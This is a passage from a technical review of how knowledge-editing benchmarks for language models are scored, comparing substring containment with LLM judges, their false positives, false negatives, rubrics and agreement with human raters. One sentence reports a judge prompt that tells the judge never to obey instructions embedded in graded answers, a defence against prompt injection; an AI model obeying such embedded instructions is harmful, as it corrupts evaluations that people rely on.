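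Results in a later paper, *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), imply a tighter limit. The paper presents an editing method that confines each update to features specific to the subject and the new fact. They made 100 single edits to popular subjects in what they describe as the benchmark's standard setup. AlphaEdit and SUIT both scored 1.000 on preservation, and MEMIT scored 0.074. If all three methods faced the same preservation questions, then by the same reasoning no more than 7.4% of those questions can have given credit for the question alone. So whether RippleEdits has a floor near 50% depends on how the evaluator implements the search, which gold answers they accept, and which questions they keep.

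MEMIT scored 0.131 on subject aliasing, where the other two methods scored 1.000. The model edited with MEMIT was getting almost everything wrong, so nearly all of the credit it gets must come from the scorer, which makes it a good test for a floor. The other two methods' perfect scores couldn't have ruled out a floor.

The obvious fix is to search only the model's output. This works well for short answers, such as those that Liu and colleagues trained their model to give, but less well when a model repeats the question. Park and colleagues describe this repetition in zsRE. A model asked "What airport is China United Airlines part of?" may reply with a whole sentence that begins "China United Airlines is part of". If the repeated words include a gold answer, the search still finds it. The evaluator would then also need to ask for short answers or remove the repeated words before scoring.

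### When the answer is in the edit instead

Verbatim questions, whose gold answer appears in the text of the edit, are a separate case, although the same string can appear in both the edit and the question. The scorer doesn't search the edit, so the model has to write the answer to get credit. An answer copied from the edit is still right, and both a string search and a judge should accept it. But verbatim questions are a weak test, because a model can copy the answer without connecting the new fact to anything else.

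Verbatim questions make up 31.9% of Liu and colleagues' test set. The table gives their results for efficacy, again with joined containment first and the judge second.

| System | Verbatim (1,373 questions) | Non-verbatim (1,586 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 17.0 / 11.6 | 4.0 / 9.2 |
| New fact placed before the question | 36.0 / 36.7 | 12.4 / 22.4 |
| Continued pretraining, all weights | 87.8 / 76.0 | 3.4 / 7.8 |
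| Continued pretraining, three layers | 48.7 / 41.8 | 4.0 / 9.7 |
| MEMIT, Wikipedia text | 21.1 / 17.0 | 5.6 / 12.7 |
| MEMIT, RippleEdits text | 26.6 / 22.5 | 5.9 / 12.7 |
| MEND, original settings | 72.7 / 64.5 | 3.0 / 8.2 |
| MEND, three layers | 69.7 / 63.5 | 3.1 / 8.2 |
| PropMEND, three layers | 73.8 / 71.1 | 14.9 / 19.3 |
| PropMEND | 78.7 / 75.7 | 17.3 / 22.4 |

The main result is the same under both scorers. The older weight-editing methods gain mostly on verbatim questions, and PropMEND is the only weight-editing method with a large gain on non-verbatim questions, from 4.0 to 17.3 by joined containment and from 9.2 to 22.4 by the judge.

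Gold answers in the questions explain almost none of that gain. The lowest joined-containment score on non-verbatim questions was 3.0, so at most 3% of those questions can contain a gold answer. On these questions, the string search gives all ten systems lower scores than the judge does, whereas on verbatim questions it gives nine of the ten higher scores.

Changing the scorer therefore doesn't solve the problem that verbatim questions cause. If the two columns are pooled by number of questions, continued pretraining of all the weights raises efficacy from 10.3 to 39.4 under the judge and from 10.0 to 42.6 under joined containment. Both results misleadingly suggest that the method propagates facts fairly well. The whole gain comes from questions the model can answer by copying, which is clear only when the columns are kept separate.

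The row for the baseline that places the fact before the question also helps to establish what text the scorer searched. The full prompt for this baseline contains the edit, and the edit contains a gold answer to every verbatim question, so any evaluator who searched the whole prompt would give it 100% on verbatim questions, whatever the model answered. It scored 36.0%, so Liu and colleagues must have searched only the question and the model's answer, without the preceding fact.

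Liu and colleagues divide the specificity questions in the same way, but their counts conflict. They report results for 165 verbatim specificity questions, while the percentages they give for each question type, including the 81.9% for forgetfulness, imply about 290. It isn't clear which count is right, so neither the split scores nor the 81.9% is a safe basis for estimating how many questions contain a gold answer.

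They also objected that many RippleEdits questions concern obscure people and places. A model that doesn't know who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's siblings, even if it has fully learned that Starmer holds the office. So they built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, around well-known entities. Each edit is a short invented biography. One describes Adam Jacobson, who was born in the US, worked in South Korea and retired to China, and a question asks for the currency of the country where he was born. The answer, the US dollar, isn't in the biography, so the model can't copy it from there.

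On this dataset they used only the judge, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. PropMEND scored 64.0 on the kind of questions it had trained on, about the same as placing the biography before the question (63.1) and far above the next best weight-editing method, MEMIT (16.0). When both the entities and the relations were new to it, PropMEND scored 17.7, while placing the biography before the question scored 51.9.

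The specificity questions ask for the same facts directly, for example "What is the currency of the U.S.?", and the unedited model scored 91.2 on them. Because the model already knew most of the answers, even a scorer that marked 47.5% of the questions correct regardless of the response would have raised the result by only about four points.

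## Accidental matches and missed answers in the model's own text

Searching only the model's output removes the credit that comes from the question. Two kinds of error remain. A wrong answer scores 1 if the gold string happens to turn up anywhere in the text (a false positive). A right answer scores 0 if the model words it in a way that the list of gold answers doesn't cover (a false negative). If *FP* and *FN* are these errors as shares of all answers, then

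containment score − true accuracy = *FP* − *FN*

Accidental matches and missed answers cancel in the average, so a containment score can be nearly right even when many of the individual scores are wrong. Which error is more common depends mostly on how much the model writes and how the gold answers are worded.

### How a wrong answer gets a match

Pohl and colleagues give an example in which the prompt is "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer is Rome. The edited model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament for over 30 years, listed the offices he had held, and at the 45th word gave Rome as his birthplace. The search matched that mention of Rome, so "the Italian Parliament" did not affect the score, though it is arguably nearly right because the Parliament sits in Rome. The model would have got the same credit for saying that De Gasperi worked in Paris, as long as it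 went on to give Rome as his birthplace.

In another example from Pohl and colleagues, the question is where *Running Mates* premieres and the gold answer is CBS. GPT2-XL answered HBO, then continued with unrelated statements about a company's headquarters and a person's mother tongue until it produced "Running Mates debuted on CBS". The unrelated statements look like the texts of other edits. Two of the editors they tested place edits in front of the question, and a model that starts reciting its prompt may eventually produce the gold string, whatever it answered first.

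A model can also mention the gold answer in order to reject it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which a search for "Edward Hopper" would count as correct. Tran took TriviaQA questions that a chat model had answered wrong twice in a row, then had the user supply the right answer to see whether the model would adopt it. On 139 such questions for Mistral 7B, containment gave a success rate of 0.72 when the user simply stated the answer and 0.71 when the user presented it as a retrieved note. A language model that read the same replies in full gave rates of 0.55 and 0.25. Mistral tends to restate the user's suggestion inside a longer sentence, sometimes only to disagree with it. The other models mostly copied the answer as given, so Tran checked them for this problem only with a search for negations.

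A similar problem can arise in knowledge editing with the baseline that puts the new fact in the prompt before the question. The model can repeat the gold string from the prompt without accepting the new fact. Editing the weights gives the model no such text to quote.

Some models give several candidates, and containment accepts such a list if any item is right. Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) instructed the LLM judge in *DIFFUPLAN*, a paper on search agents, to reject any answer that lists several possibilities.

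Very short gold answers are the most likely to match by accident. One of Pohl and colleagues' questions asks whether Julius Hoffman is still alive, and the gold answer is "no". The model wrote that someone found Hoffman dead at home, which the raters were told to accept as correct, and its text broke off at "The cause of death has not". The gold answer matches this text only because "not" contains "no". The score is right, but it would have been the same if the model had written that Hoffman had not died.

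*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* offers a partial remedy.

The main score in this 2026 paper counts a match only when the gold answer appears as a complete word or phrase, so "not" no longer counts as a match for "no". In the Hoffman example, however, this change would turn a correct score into a false negative. Whole-word matching also doesn't prevent accidental matches in birthplaces, denials or lists.

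### How a right answer is missed

Pohl and colleagues' search is case-sensitive. When asked for the main mineral in lithium batteries, an edited model began "Lithium is the main component of the anode", which one could accept. The gold answer is "lithium" in lowercase, so the search skipped the first word and found its match at the 22nd, in "lithium salts". Pohl and colleagues generated 20 tokens for their main comparison, so this answer would have scored 0 there. They write that ignoring case would add false negatives, but it can only add matches, so they presumably mean false positives.

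Lower-casing removes differences in capitalization but not other differences in form. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which a model may write as "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". A model may also write "six" where the gold answer is "6". In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), seven gold titles, such as "SustainabilityReporting", run their words together. The search failed to find the gold title in twelve answers, but ten of them contained it with normal spacing.

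Stray formatting can have the same effect. Tran's Llama 3 model kept writing past the end of its turn, producing a role label and then repeating its answer. The whole-word search missed answers that were stuck to the label, and cutting the text off just before the label changed 9 to 19% of the scores for the model's second replies. A plain substring search would have found many of the missed answers.

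An incomplete list of aliases can also make a model appear to forget. When Tran's simulated users stated the right answer to a model that had already given it, some models seemed to switch from right to wrong. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, at least 80% of these apparent losses came from alias matching.

Some evaluators try to catch more right answers by matching in both directions, so that an answer also counts if it is part of a gold answer, as "Roosevelt" is of "Franklin Roosevelt". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which presents a training method for factual questions called CorVer, measured the effect. On 35,821 questions, 457 of the untrained model's answers matched only in the reverse direction, compared with 132 after CorVer training. Dropping the reverse match lowered the untrained model's average accuracy by 1.48 points and CorVer's by 0.31, so the reverse match had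 helped the untrained model almost five times as much.

### What hand ratings of edited models show

Pohl and colleagues had people check the search on answers from edited models. They ran four editors (MEMIT, LoRA, all edits placed in the prompt, and the four closest edits retrieved into the prompt) on GPT-J and GPT2-XL, applying 16 edits at a time. They used 2,048 examples from each of zsRE, CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, generated 64 tokens per question, and computed the containment score at every length up to 64.

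They then rated 200 examples by hand. In 150 of them, at least one editor had produced its first match in the second half of the text, after token 32. In the other 50, the editors had matched early or not at all. Raters saw the question, the expected answers and the generated text, and judged whether the model's *first* answer was correct. A model that says HBO and only later mentions the expected answer, CBS, is therefore rated wrong.

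False negatives were rare once the model had generated at least 10 tokens, partly because accidental matches make the search count right answers it would otherwise miss, as in the lithium example. False positives increased as the text grew beyond about 30 tokens.

False positives did not increase equally for all editors. On GPT-J, the retrieval editor gained on the plain in-context editor as the text got longer, and the ratings suggest that most of this gain came from false positives. Pohl and colleagues suspected that the retrieval editor led the model to write more varied text, which would give it more chances to match a gold answer. They counted distinct sequences of up to five tokens and found that the retrieval editor's text was more varied on most of the benchmarks. On MQuAKE its text was less varied, yet it still gained more from false positives, so the cause remains unclear.

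They also compared the search with two LLM judges, using the human ratings as the standard. The judges had to assume that the edited fact was true and decide whether the model's first answer was correct. The table gives the share of GPT-J answers on which each scorer agreed with the raters, with the text cut at 24 tokens.

| Benchmark | String matching | Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
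| zsRE | 0.882 | 0.903 | 0.625 |
| CounterFact | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.647 |
| MQuAKE | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.654 |
| RippleEdits | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.757 |

The larger judge did slightly better than the search, and the smaller one did far worse. The published figures are consistent with 600 answers, 144 each for zsRE and RippleEdits and 156 each for the other two. That total also matches four editors on 150 late examples, so the other 50 examples may not be included. If these counts are right, the larger judge, Qwen, agreed with the raters on only ten more answers than the search did, six of them on CounterFact. That difference could easily be chance, especially since the four answers to each question aren't independent.

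The cut at 24 tokens also favours the search. Most examples in the sample have a match after token 32, and the cut excludes all of these late matches. The comparison therefore leaves out the errors that the sample was chosen to reveal. At 64 tokens, the search would probably have agreed with the raters less often.

For the same reason, the false-positive rates in the sample don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. Examples without a late match are the great majority of the data, and Pohl and colleagues had to reweight their results to estimate the overall rates. The study is also limited by its models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, which date from 2021 and 2019 and were not trained to follow instructions. After answering a question, they often continue with new questions or facts, whereas a recent chat model usually stops or elaborates on its answer. The study is therefore good evidence that late matches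 are often accidental, but weak evidence about how often they occur with current models.

### A case where missed answers dominate

*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) found a large gap in the opposite direction. Its method, prompt distillation, teaches a model the content of whole documents instead of single facts. The model, without the document, learns to predict the same next-token probabilities as a copy of itself that has the document in its prompt. The tests used 1,000 questions from each of four sources (Amazon reviews, Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles and Reddit posts) and allowed answers of up to 500 tokens.

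They scored the answers with a judge, Llama 3 8B, and with a substring search that ignored capitals, punctuation and common words such as articles. They regraded the main experiments with a larger judge, Qwen2.5 32B. The table averages their published scores for Llama 3 8B over the four sources. "Retrieval" means the model also had seven retrieved documents in its prompt.

| Method | Llama judge | Qwen judge | Substring | Llama judge minus substring |
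|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt distillation | 88.4 | 87.9 | 69.1 | 19.3 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80.7 | 79.5 | 62.7 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the raw documents | 46.5 | 44.4 | 38.2 | 8.3 |
| Original model | 35.6 | 28.9 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| Prompt distillation with retrieval | 90.0 | 90.6 | 78.1 | 11.9 |
| Fine-tuning with distractor documents, with retrieval | 89.7 | 89.6 | 73.4 | 16.3 |
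| Original model with retrieval | 89.2 | 88.6 | 73.4 | 15.8 |

Judge errors can't explain most of the 19.3-point gap for prompt distillation. Kujanpää and colleagues checked 1,000 of the Llama judge's grades by hand and found 2.2% clearly wrong. Over 90% of those errors were right answers that the judge had rejected. In the prompt distillation part of the check, only one of the 328 answers the judge accepted was clearly wrong. Since 19.3 is 22% of 88.4, the search must therefore have missed at least a fifth of the right answers.

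They attribute the gap partly to the wordiness of chat models, but extra words can't lower a containment score, so the cause must be the choice of words. The gold answers are copied from the original passages. One gold answer in the examples given to the judge is "not getting a haircut", and a model that wrote "refusing to cut his hair" would be right without matching it. The gap was widest on Amazon reviews (27.0 points) and narrowest on *New York Times* articles (14.0), probably because more of the answers in news articles are names and dates, which are harder to reword. The editing benchmarks also ask mostly for names, and MQuAKE and RippleEdits supply aliases for them, which helps explain why Pohl and colleagues saw so few false negatives.

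Kujanpää and colleagues attribute the smaller gap with retrieval to copying. A model with the passage in its prompt can reuse the exact words of the gold answer, while a model answering from memory is more likely to paraphrase. The small gap for fine-tuning on the raw documents fits this explanation, since that model was trained to reproduce their sentences.

Retrieval brings the search and Llama judge scores closer together for both the original model and prompt distillation. For every 100 answers that the Llama judge accepted, the search found about 56 matches for the original model without retrieval and 82 with it. For prompt distillation, the figures are 78 and 87. The original model's gap in points is about the same with and without retrieval, but that comparison is misleading because the model answers far fewer questions correctly without retrieval. The figure of 56 is probably too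 low, because the Qwen judge accepted only 28.9% of the original model's answers without retrieval, compared with the Llama judge's 35.6%. The hand check didn't cover those answers, so some of the gap may come from the Llama judge being too lenient.

The choice of scorer affects one of the paper's main comparisons. Prompt distillation without retrieval trails the original model with retrieval by 0.8 points under the Llama judge (88.4 vs. 89.2), but by 4.3 points under substring matching (69.1 vs. 73.4). The scorer could similarly affect comparisons between editing a model's weights and placing the fact in its prompt. The prompt supplies the gold answer's wording, so the model is more likely to include that wording whether its answer is right or wrong, which raises the prompt-based method's substring score.

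### Measurements with newer systems

More recent comparisons in question answering mostly show smaller gaps. *Beyond Math and Code* scored three versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 300 questions, both by substring and with a judge. The untrained model scored 42.0 by substring and 44.0 by the judge, a rival training method scored 47.0 and 47.3, and CorVer scored 52.3 and 54.3. The order is the same under both, and no gap exceeds two points. Such small gaps could mean that both scorers are nearly always right, or that their errors cancel. *The Copy Ceiling* found some cancellation, with some answers containing a gold title without asserting the fact and others asserting the fact without a match.

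Zhou and colleagues compared a substring search with a Qwen3.5 9B judge answer by answer, so disagreements in opposite directions couldn't cancel out as they can in average scores. The two scorers gave the same verdict on 92.7% of answers across twelve systems and 1,625 questions. Their average scores differed by much less for one of the five search agents than for the other four.

| Search agent | Substring | Judge | Difference |
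|---|---|---|---|
| Search-o1 | 39.50 | 46.25 | 6.75 |
| Search-R1 | 33.90 | 37.75 | 3.85 |
| R1-Searcher | 46.55 | 52.60 | 6.05 |
| DLLM-Searcher | 36.25 | 36.65 | 0.40 |
| DiffuPlan | 48.45 | 55.30 | 6.85 |

DLLM-Searcher writes much longer answers than the others, which gives more chances for an accidental match. Those extra matches would make up for the right answers that substring matching missed, so the small difference between this agent's substring and judge scores probably doesn't mean that substring matching was more accurate for it. The effect is large enough to change the order, because DLLM-Searcher beats Search-R1 by 2.35 points on substring matching but loses to it by 1.10 points with the judge.

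Incomplete gold answers remain a problem even with stronger models. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, strict exact match missed about 47% of the answers that reviewers finally counted as correct, and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking rose from fifth to third place after the review. Containment would have recovered only some of these answers, because it can't match a valid answer that is missing from the reference list. Native speakers labelled about 6% of the responses as valid answers different from the reference.

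Containment works best when the answer is a single name and the model writes nothing else. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) told its models to reply briefly to questions such as where in England Judi Dench was born. A manual check of 200 randomly chosen answers found no scoring errors, so the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. The models wrote "York" or "Birmingham" and stopped, so there was no later text that could contain an accidental match.

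Short answers do less to prevent false negatives. Liu and colleagues' Llama model also gave short answers, but even before any edit, its string-search score on non-verbatim efficacy questions was less than half its judge score. Either the search missed more than half of the right answers, or the judge accepted many wrong ones.

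## How an LLM judge decides, and where it errs

An LLM judge can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference answer, which a string search can't. But its verdict depends on its instructions, the model used, and the length of the text it grades. When a judge and a string search disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may follow different rules about what counts as a correct answer.

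### One call to a judge

The evaluator fills in a template with the question *q*, the gold answer *a* and the edited model's answer *â*. The template also contains a rubric *R*, a set of grading instructions that usually includes examples. The judge model *J* writes a reply, and a short program *g* (the parser) turns that reply into a number:

judge score = *g*(*J*(*R*, *q*, *a*, *â*))

The same answer can therefore get a different score if the evaluator changes the rubric, the judge model or the parser.

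The examples in Yang and colleagues' QAEdit rubric all use a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. "sasha and malia obama" is correct, despite the order and the missing capitals. "Malia." is incorrect because it leaves out a name, and "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because it adds one. The judge then sees the real question, the gold answer and the model's answer, and replies "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect.

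Parsing the judge's reply can go wrong. Yang and colleagues ask for the word CORRECT or INCORRECT at one point and for a single letter at another, so a judge might reply in either form. A program that searched the reply for "CORRECT" would also find it inside "INCORRECT" and pass every answer, the same weakness that containment matching has. *AnchorMem* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for language models, uses the labels CORRECT and WRONG, which don't overlap. Its prompt still includes a warning that a reply with both words "will break the evaluation script".

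The order of the reply matters too. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the judge write a one- or two-sentence rationale before the scores. A language model writes from left to right, so the rationale can affect the scores only if it comes first. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) require the judge to quote evidence from the answer, which lets a person check a verdict quickly. They also tell the judge never to obey instructions inside an answer, a sensible precaution because the answer is part of the judge's prompt.

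### The prompts in use

Yang and colleagues adapted their prompt from the grader for SimpleQA, one of the datasets behind QAEdit. They dropped SimpleQA's third label, "not attempted", so a refusal to answer presumably counts as incorrect. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) reuses the prompt almost word for word to test an editor that avoids updates in directions that the model's other abilities depend on. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses this grading prompt. Its method trains into a model's weights what the model could otherwise do only with extra text in its prompt.

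| Paper | Judge model | Verdict | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Correct or incorrect | A repeated answer fails |
| Ikram and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Correct or incorrect | Same prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning | Correct or incorrect | Same prompt |
| Liu and colleagues (PropMEND) | GPT-4o-mini | 0 to 10 | Partial credit |
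| Ye and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 to 5 | An answer based on the old fact scores 0 |
| Baser and colleagues | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Correct, incorrect or uncertain | Mentioning the gold answer isn't enough |

*CrispEdit* and *Cortex* use the same rubric with different judge models, so a difference between their scores could come from the change of judge. Liu and colleagues used a 0-to-10 scale, which is why their forgetfulness scores didn't correspond to whole numbers of questions.

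The most lenient judge prompts come from research on memory. *AnchorMem* instructs the judge to be "generous" and accept any answer that "touches on the same topic as the gold answer", and *H-Mem* (2026) similarly requires the "same fact or topic". Neither wording would suit knowledge editing, where the old and new answers nearly always share a topic. If an edit changes the prime minister's party from Conservative to Labour, the old answer, "Conservative Party", is wrong but still on topic. A capable judge would probably reject it anyway, but it would have to ignore part of its instructions.

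### Disagreements that come from the rule

The next table applies containment and two rubrics to seven answers. The Röntgen answer, shortened here, and the Mary Kom answer are outputs that Yang and colleagues collected from edited models. The Obama and Koke answers are examples from the rubrics, and the answers about Labour are invented. "Probably" marks a verdict that no rule or example in the prompt settles directly.

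| Kind of answer | Gold answer | Model's answer | Containment | Yang's rubric | Baser's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" | 1 | Incorrect | Correct |
| Extra name | Malia and Sasha | "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" | 0 | Incorrect | Probably correct |
| Partial list | Malia and Sasha | "Malia." | 0 | Incorrect | Probably incorrect |
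| Two roles | midfielder | "a striker, but he's also a midfielder" | 1 | Probably incorrect | Correct |
| Hedge | Labour | "Either Labour or the Conservatives" | 1 | Probably incorrect | Probably uncertain, which counts as wrong |
| Retraction | Labour | "Labour. No, the Conservatives" | 1 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Different fact | Mary Kom | "Mary Kom is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics" | 1 | Probably correct | Probably incorrect |

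The two rubrics score repetition in opposite ways because they serve different purposes, so a judge that follows either one makes no error when scoring it. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether an edited model is usable, and someone who asks who won the first Nobel Prize in physics doesn't want the name repeated over and over. Baser and colleagues were testing whether a model can recall a fact, and a model that repeats Röntgen's name has recalled it.

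The choice matters a lot in editing because edited models often fail to stop generating text. In one of Ikram and colleagues' examples, Llama 3 models edited by fine-tuning and by a method called Adam-NSCL began with the target answer and then repeated its last syllables dozens of times. Ye and colleagues avoid the choice by scoring factuality, which is whether the answer uses the edited fact, separately from fluency, which is whether the text is coherent and free of loops. A looping answer could score well on factuality and badly on fluency.

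The retraction fails under both rubrics, but it would pass under Pohl and colleagues' first-answer rule. Ye and colleagues would give it 0, because their example of a zero is an output in which the model states the edited fact, then takes it back and answers from the original fact.

Yang and colleagues' prompt doesn't cover the Mary Kom answer. When asked who was the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, the model wrote a sentence that attached the gold name to a fact about boxing. Yang and colleagues list this output as an example of irrelevant information that shorter outputs would have hidden. Yet their rubric penalises only missing, contradictory or repeated information, and nothing in the sentence contradicts "Mary Kom". Baser and colleagues require the gold answer to fill the relation in the question, which this sentence arguably doesn't do.

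Even a long rubric leaves some answers open to judgment. Baser and colleagues accept "the Iranian Air Force" when the question is who produces the Shahab-1 missile and the gold answer is "Iran". They reject "a group of Japanese artists" when the question is where niboshi was created and the gold answer is "Japan", because the creators' nationality doesn't establish the place. They also accept "the Indian subcontinent" for "India" as a policy in their study. Another careful evaluator could decide any of these cases differently, and Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the Iranian case depends on how one interprets the relation.

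### When the gold answer is false

In ordinary question answering, a judge that relies on its own knowledge will usually reach the right verdict, because the gold answer is normally true. It is more likely to err in knowledge editing, where many test edits are false. For example, one item in Ye and colleagues' data changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The judge might accept "London" from a model that had ignored the edit (a false positive) or reject "Philadelphia" (a false negative).

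Evaluators try to prevent this in the prompt. Pohl and colleagues tell their judges to take the edit as true. Yang and colleagues ask for a grade "according to the gold target" but don't warn the judge that the target may be false. Baser and colleagues forbid the judge to fact-check the gold answer, but they use the judge only on unedited models, whose gold answers are true, so their results don't test that instruction. Ye and colleagues give the most explicit instructions, with a scale that distinguishes the new fact from the original and gives 0 to any answer that uses the original or rejects the new one.

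Unedited models can show whether such instructions work. An unedited model tends to give the true answer, so it should score near zero against false gold answers unless the judge substitutes its own knowledge. On CounterFact, Ikram and colleagues' unedited Llama 3 model scored 1.2% with a short instruction before each question and 0.3% without it. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adding a training stage after editing, reports 0.6% for the same unedited model, also with an LLM judge.

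These figures mean little unless the model knew the true answers, and Baser and colleagues' results suggest that it often did. They tested the same Llama 3 model on 1,000 CounterFact facts, and their judge found the original, true answer in 52.8% of the model's outputs. A judge that graded by real-world truth would therefore have scored the unedited model at around 50%, not 1%. Together, the figures imply that GPT-4o-mini accepted at most about 2% of the true answers it should have rejected. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and samples.

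Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern on harder questions, which require the model to combine the edited fact with another. Four models scored between 3.4 and 8.4 out of 100 for factuality before editing, and between 47.4 and 60.8 after editing with MEMIT.

After Yang and colleagues edited Llama 3 with FT-M, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 91.6% of the model's answers to the edited CounterFact questions. It therefore rejected at most 8.4% because the gold answer was false, and some of those rejected answers probably didn't match the gold answer anyway.

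These checks mostly cover easy cases, in which the model writes either the gold answer or something clearly different. Judging is harder when the model words the gold answer differently. If the gold answer is "Beijing" and the model writes "the Chinese capital", the judge has to use the fact that these are the same place while ignoring the fact that the University of Glasgow, the subject of the edit, isn't there. A high score on "Philadelphia" is little evidence that it can do both at once.

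Sometimes the final answer can't show whether the edit worked. One of Ye and colleagues' items changes an official language from English to German and then asks for the language family, which is Germanic in both cases. A judge that sees only the question and the gold answer must give an unedited model full credit. Ye and colleagues' rubric instead requires reasoning from the new fact, and their edited Qwen3.5 model does name German before giving the family. But if a model correctly replies with only "Germanic", the judge has no reasoning to assess.

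A gold answer can also be garbled. In the looping example above, the question is what voice type the singer Marina Rebeka has, and the edit target is "mezzo-srano", presumably a misspelling of "mezzo-soprano". The model edited with CrispEdit reproduced the misspelling exactly, while AlphaEdit's model wrote "mezzo-soprano" and UltraEdit's wrote "mezzo soprano". A containment search would fail both correctly spelled answers and pass CrispEdit's, along with the looping ones. A judge might pass the correctly spelled answers if it used its own knowledge to recognise the misspelling, but an instruction never to question the gold answer could discourage this.

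### Agreement with people

Ye and colleagues compared their judge with human raters, who used the same rubric to score the first 100 outputs from edited models on multi-hop questions.

| Score (0 to 5) | Judge's average | Human average | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 3.21 | 3.17 | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Fluency | 4.34 | 4.39 | 0.861 | 0.753 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely they agree on the order of the answers. The factuality result is good. The judge's average score is almost equal to the raters', so the judge was neither much stricter nor much more lenient overall. This is also evidence against a strong tendency to reject false gold answers, which would have lowered the judge's average.

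Ye and colleagues cite the very small p-values as evidence of reliability, but these only rule out that the judge's scores are unrelated to the human ones. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how precisely the 100 outputs estimate the correlation. A standard calculation, which treats the outputs as a random sample, gives a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.92 for factuality. Even a high correlation doesn't show what share of the judge's verdicts are wrong. To measure that, an evaluator would need to choose a cut-off between right and wrong, such as 4, and count how often the judge's and raters' scores fell on different sides of it.

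A validation covers only the judge, rubric and type of answer tested. In Pohl and colleagues' comparison with human raters, the choice of judge model alone made a large difference. Yang and colleagues say that human validation found their judge to be closer to human judgement than exact match was, but they give no figures. Even a precise figure for GPT-4o-mini would not apply to Zhang and colleagues, who used the same prompt with Gemini 3 Pro, although a stronger model may well do better.

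Verdicts can also change when the evaluator repeats the run. Ye and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, which makes it choose its most probable next token and so reduces random variation. Zhang and colleagues left the sampling settings at the service's defaults for their editing judge, but graded seven generated answers per question. If a judge randomly reversed a share *f* of its verdicts on *n* answers, the average score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of

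100 × √(*f*(1 − *f*) / *n*) percentage points

Suppose *f* is 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Zhang and colleagues edit 50 facts. Seven answers to one question about each fact would give 350 verdicts, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With Ikram and colleagues' 3,000 edits and one answer for each, the standard deviation would be about 0.4 points. Random reversals could hide a difference of one or two points between editors in a small test, but they are very unlikely to produce a ten-point difference. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, repeating the runs or setting the temperature to 0 would not correct it.

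### What a judge adds to string matching

Baser and colleagues directly compare an LLM judge with a strict string rule, which counts an output as correct only if it begins with the gold answer after normalisation. They developed MEMENTO, which learns a prefix that, when placed before a question, brings back the answer an edited model gave before the edit. They also tested whether these prefixes help unedited models recall facts.

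| Unedited model | Judge, no prefix | String rule, no prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21.7 | 14.6 |
| GPT-J | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3 | 52.8 | 29.1 |
| Average | 35.8 | 21.1 |

One reason for the gap is that the string rule rejects "the Boeing Company" when the gold answer is "Boeing", because the output begins with "the". A containment rule, which checks whether the gold answer appears anywhere in the output, would accept "the Boeing Company", but it would reject "Iranian" for "Iran" if it required a whole-word match. It would also accept "It's not jazz" for "jazz", which the judge's instructions exclude.

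With MEMENTO's prefixes, the average score rose to 55.1 by the judge, a relative improvement of 54%, and to 50.9 by the string rule, a relative improvement of 141%. Much of the difference between these improvements probably comes from where the answer appears. The training makes the original answer more probable immediately after the question, so the model gets better at both recalling the answer and putting it first. Both raise the string-rule score, but the judge is supposed to score only recall, so the judge's smaller improvement is the better estimate of how much recall improved.

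The judge was sometimes stricter than the string rule. For GPT2-XL with a prefix trained on a MEMIT-edited model, the string rule gave 40.6% and the judge 39.2%. So at least 1.4% of the outputs must have begun with the gold answer but failed with the judge. Some may have contradicted that answer later, or the gold answer may have been the first word of a different name, as "Dodge" is in "Dodge Viper". The rest would be judge errors. The scores alone can't separate these cases, but the quotations that Baser and colleagues require from the judge would make them easy to inspect.

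### Long answers and short targets

Gu and colleagues argue that grading long outputs against short targets introduces significant bias. They note that most editing targets have fewer than five tokens, while evaluators often let the model write as many as 512 before the judge grades the output. They also consider judges expensive and highly sensitive to prompt wording, and point out that a judge, like a string search, checks only the surface text and not whether the edit replaced the model's old belief.

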